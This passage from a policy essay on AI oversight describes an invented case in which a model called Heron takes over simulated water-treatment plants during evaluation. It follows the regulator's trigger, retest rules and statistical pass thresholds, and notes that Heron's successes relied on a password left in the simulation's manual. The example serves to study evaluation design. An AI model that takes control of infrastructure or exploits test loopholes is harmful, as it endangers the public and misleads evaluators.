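Appeals are often slow. The EU began its case against the American duties in November 2004 and got a final ruling nearly four years later, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. An AI tribunal would have to decide within weeks. It could do so more easily if it checked only whether the authority had followed its published trigger and lifting condition, instead of repeating the tests. Developers have more money for lawyers than the public does, so outside researchers should be able to appeal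 when an authority lifts a restriction too soon.

### One model from trigger to lifting

This example is invented. A developer plans to sell access to a model called Heron and later publish its weights. An outside evaluator finds that Heron took control of a simulated water-treatment plant in 4 of 20 attempts. The authority's published trigger is 3 successes in 20, so it restricts Heron to vetted security firms and water companies for 90 days. It also bars the developer from publishing the weights until Heron passes a separate test.

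A week later, the authority publishes the claim it will test. The claim is that Heron, with its filters off and a fixed amount of computing time, can take over at least 10 percent of realistic water plants, and does so at least twice as often as the strongest model already on sale. The authority chooses two evaluators, and the developer pays. Each evaluator builds 30 new practice networks with active defenders, and a human expert breaks into several of them to make sure it is possible.

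The restriction on sales will end if Heron takes over two or fewer of the 60 networks, or if the model already on sale does about as well. If neither happens, six or more successes will keep the restriction in place until the developer has better safeguards, and three to five will lead to one more round on new networks. If that round is also unclear, the restriction will end on its expiry date. The table gives the chance that models of different ability would pass the first round by succeeding on two or fewer networks.

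| True success rate | Chance of two or fewer successes in 60 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 88% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | Less than 0.1% |

A model at the 10 percent level would pass by luck about one time in 20. The authority could reduce that risk by allowing only one success, but it would then hold back more models that are nearly harmless.

The developer delivers the unfiltered version of Heron ten days late, so the authority moves the expiry date from day 90 to day 100. During the retest, a newspaper reports that Heron writes convincing scam emails. The authority may investigate, but it can't use the emails to extend a restriction it imposed because of water plants.

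Heron takes over two of the 60 networks, and the comparison model takes over one. The evaluators also discover that in all four of its successes in the first test, Heron had used a password that the designers of the simulated plant had left in its manual. On day 85 the authority lifts the restriction on sales and publishes these results.

The weights remain restricted. For the separate test, the evaluators retrain Heron on examples of attacks and run it on 300 networks, where it succeeds 33 times. After the same training, the best open-weight model succeeds six times.

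Seven months later, another company publishes an open-weight model that does as well as the retrained Heron. The authority lets Heron's developer publish the weights and explains that withholding them no longer keeps this ability from anyone.
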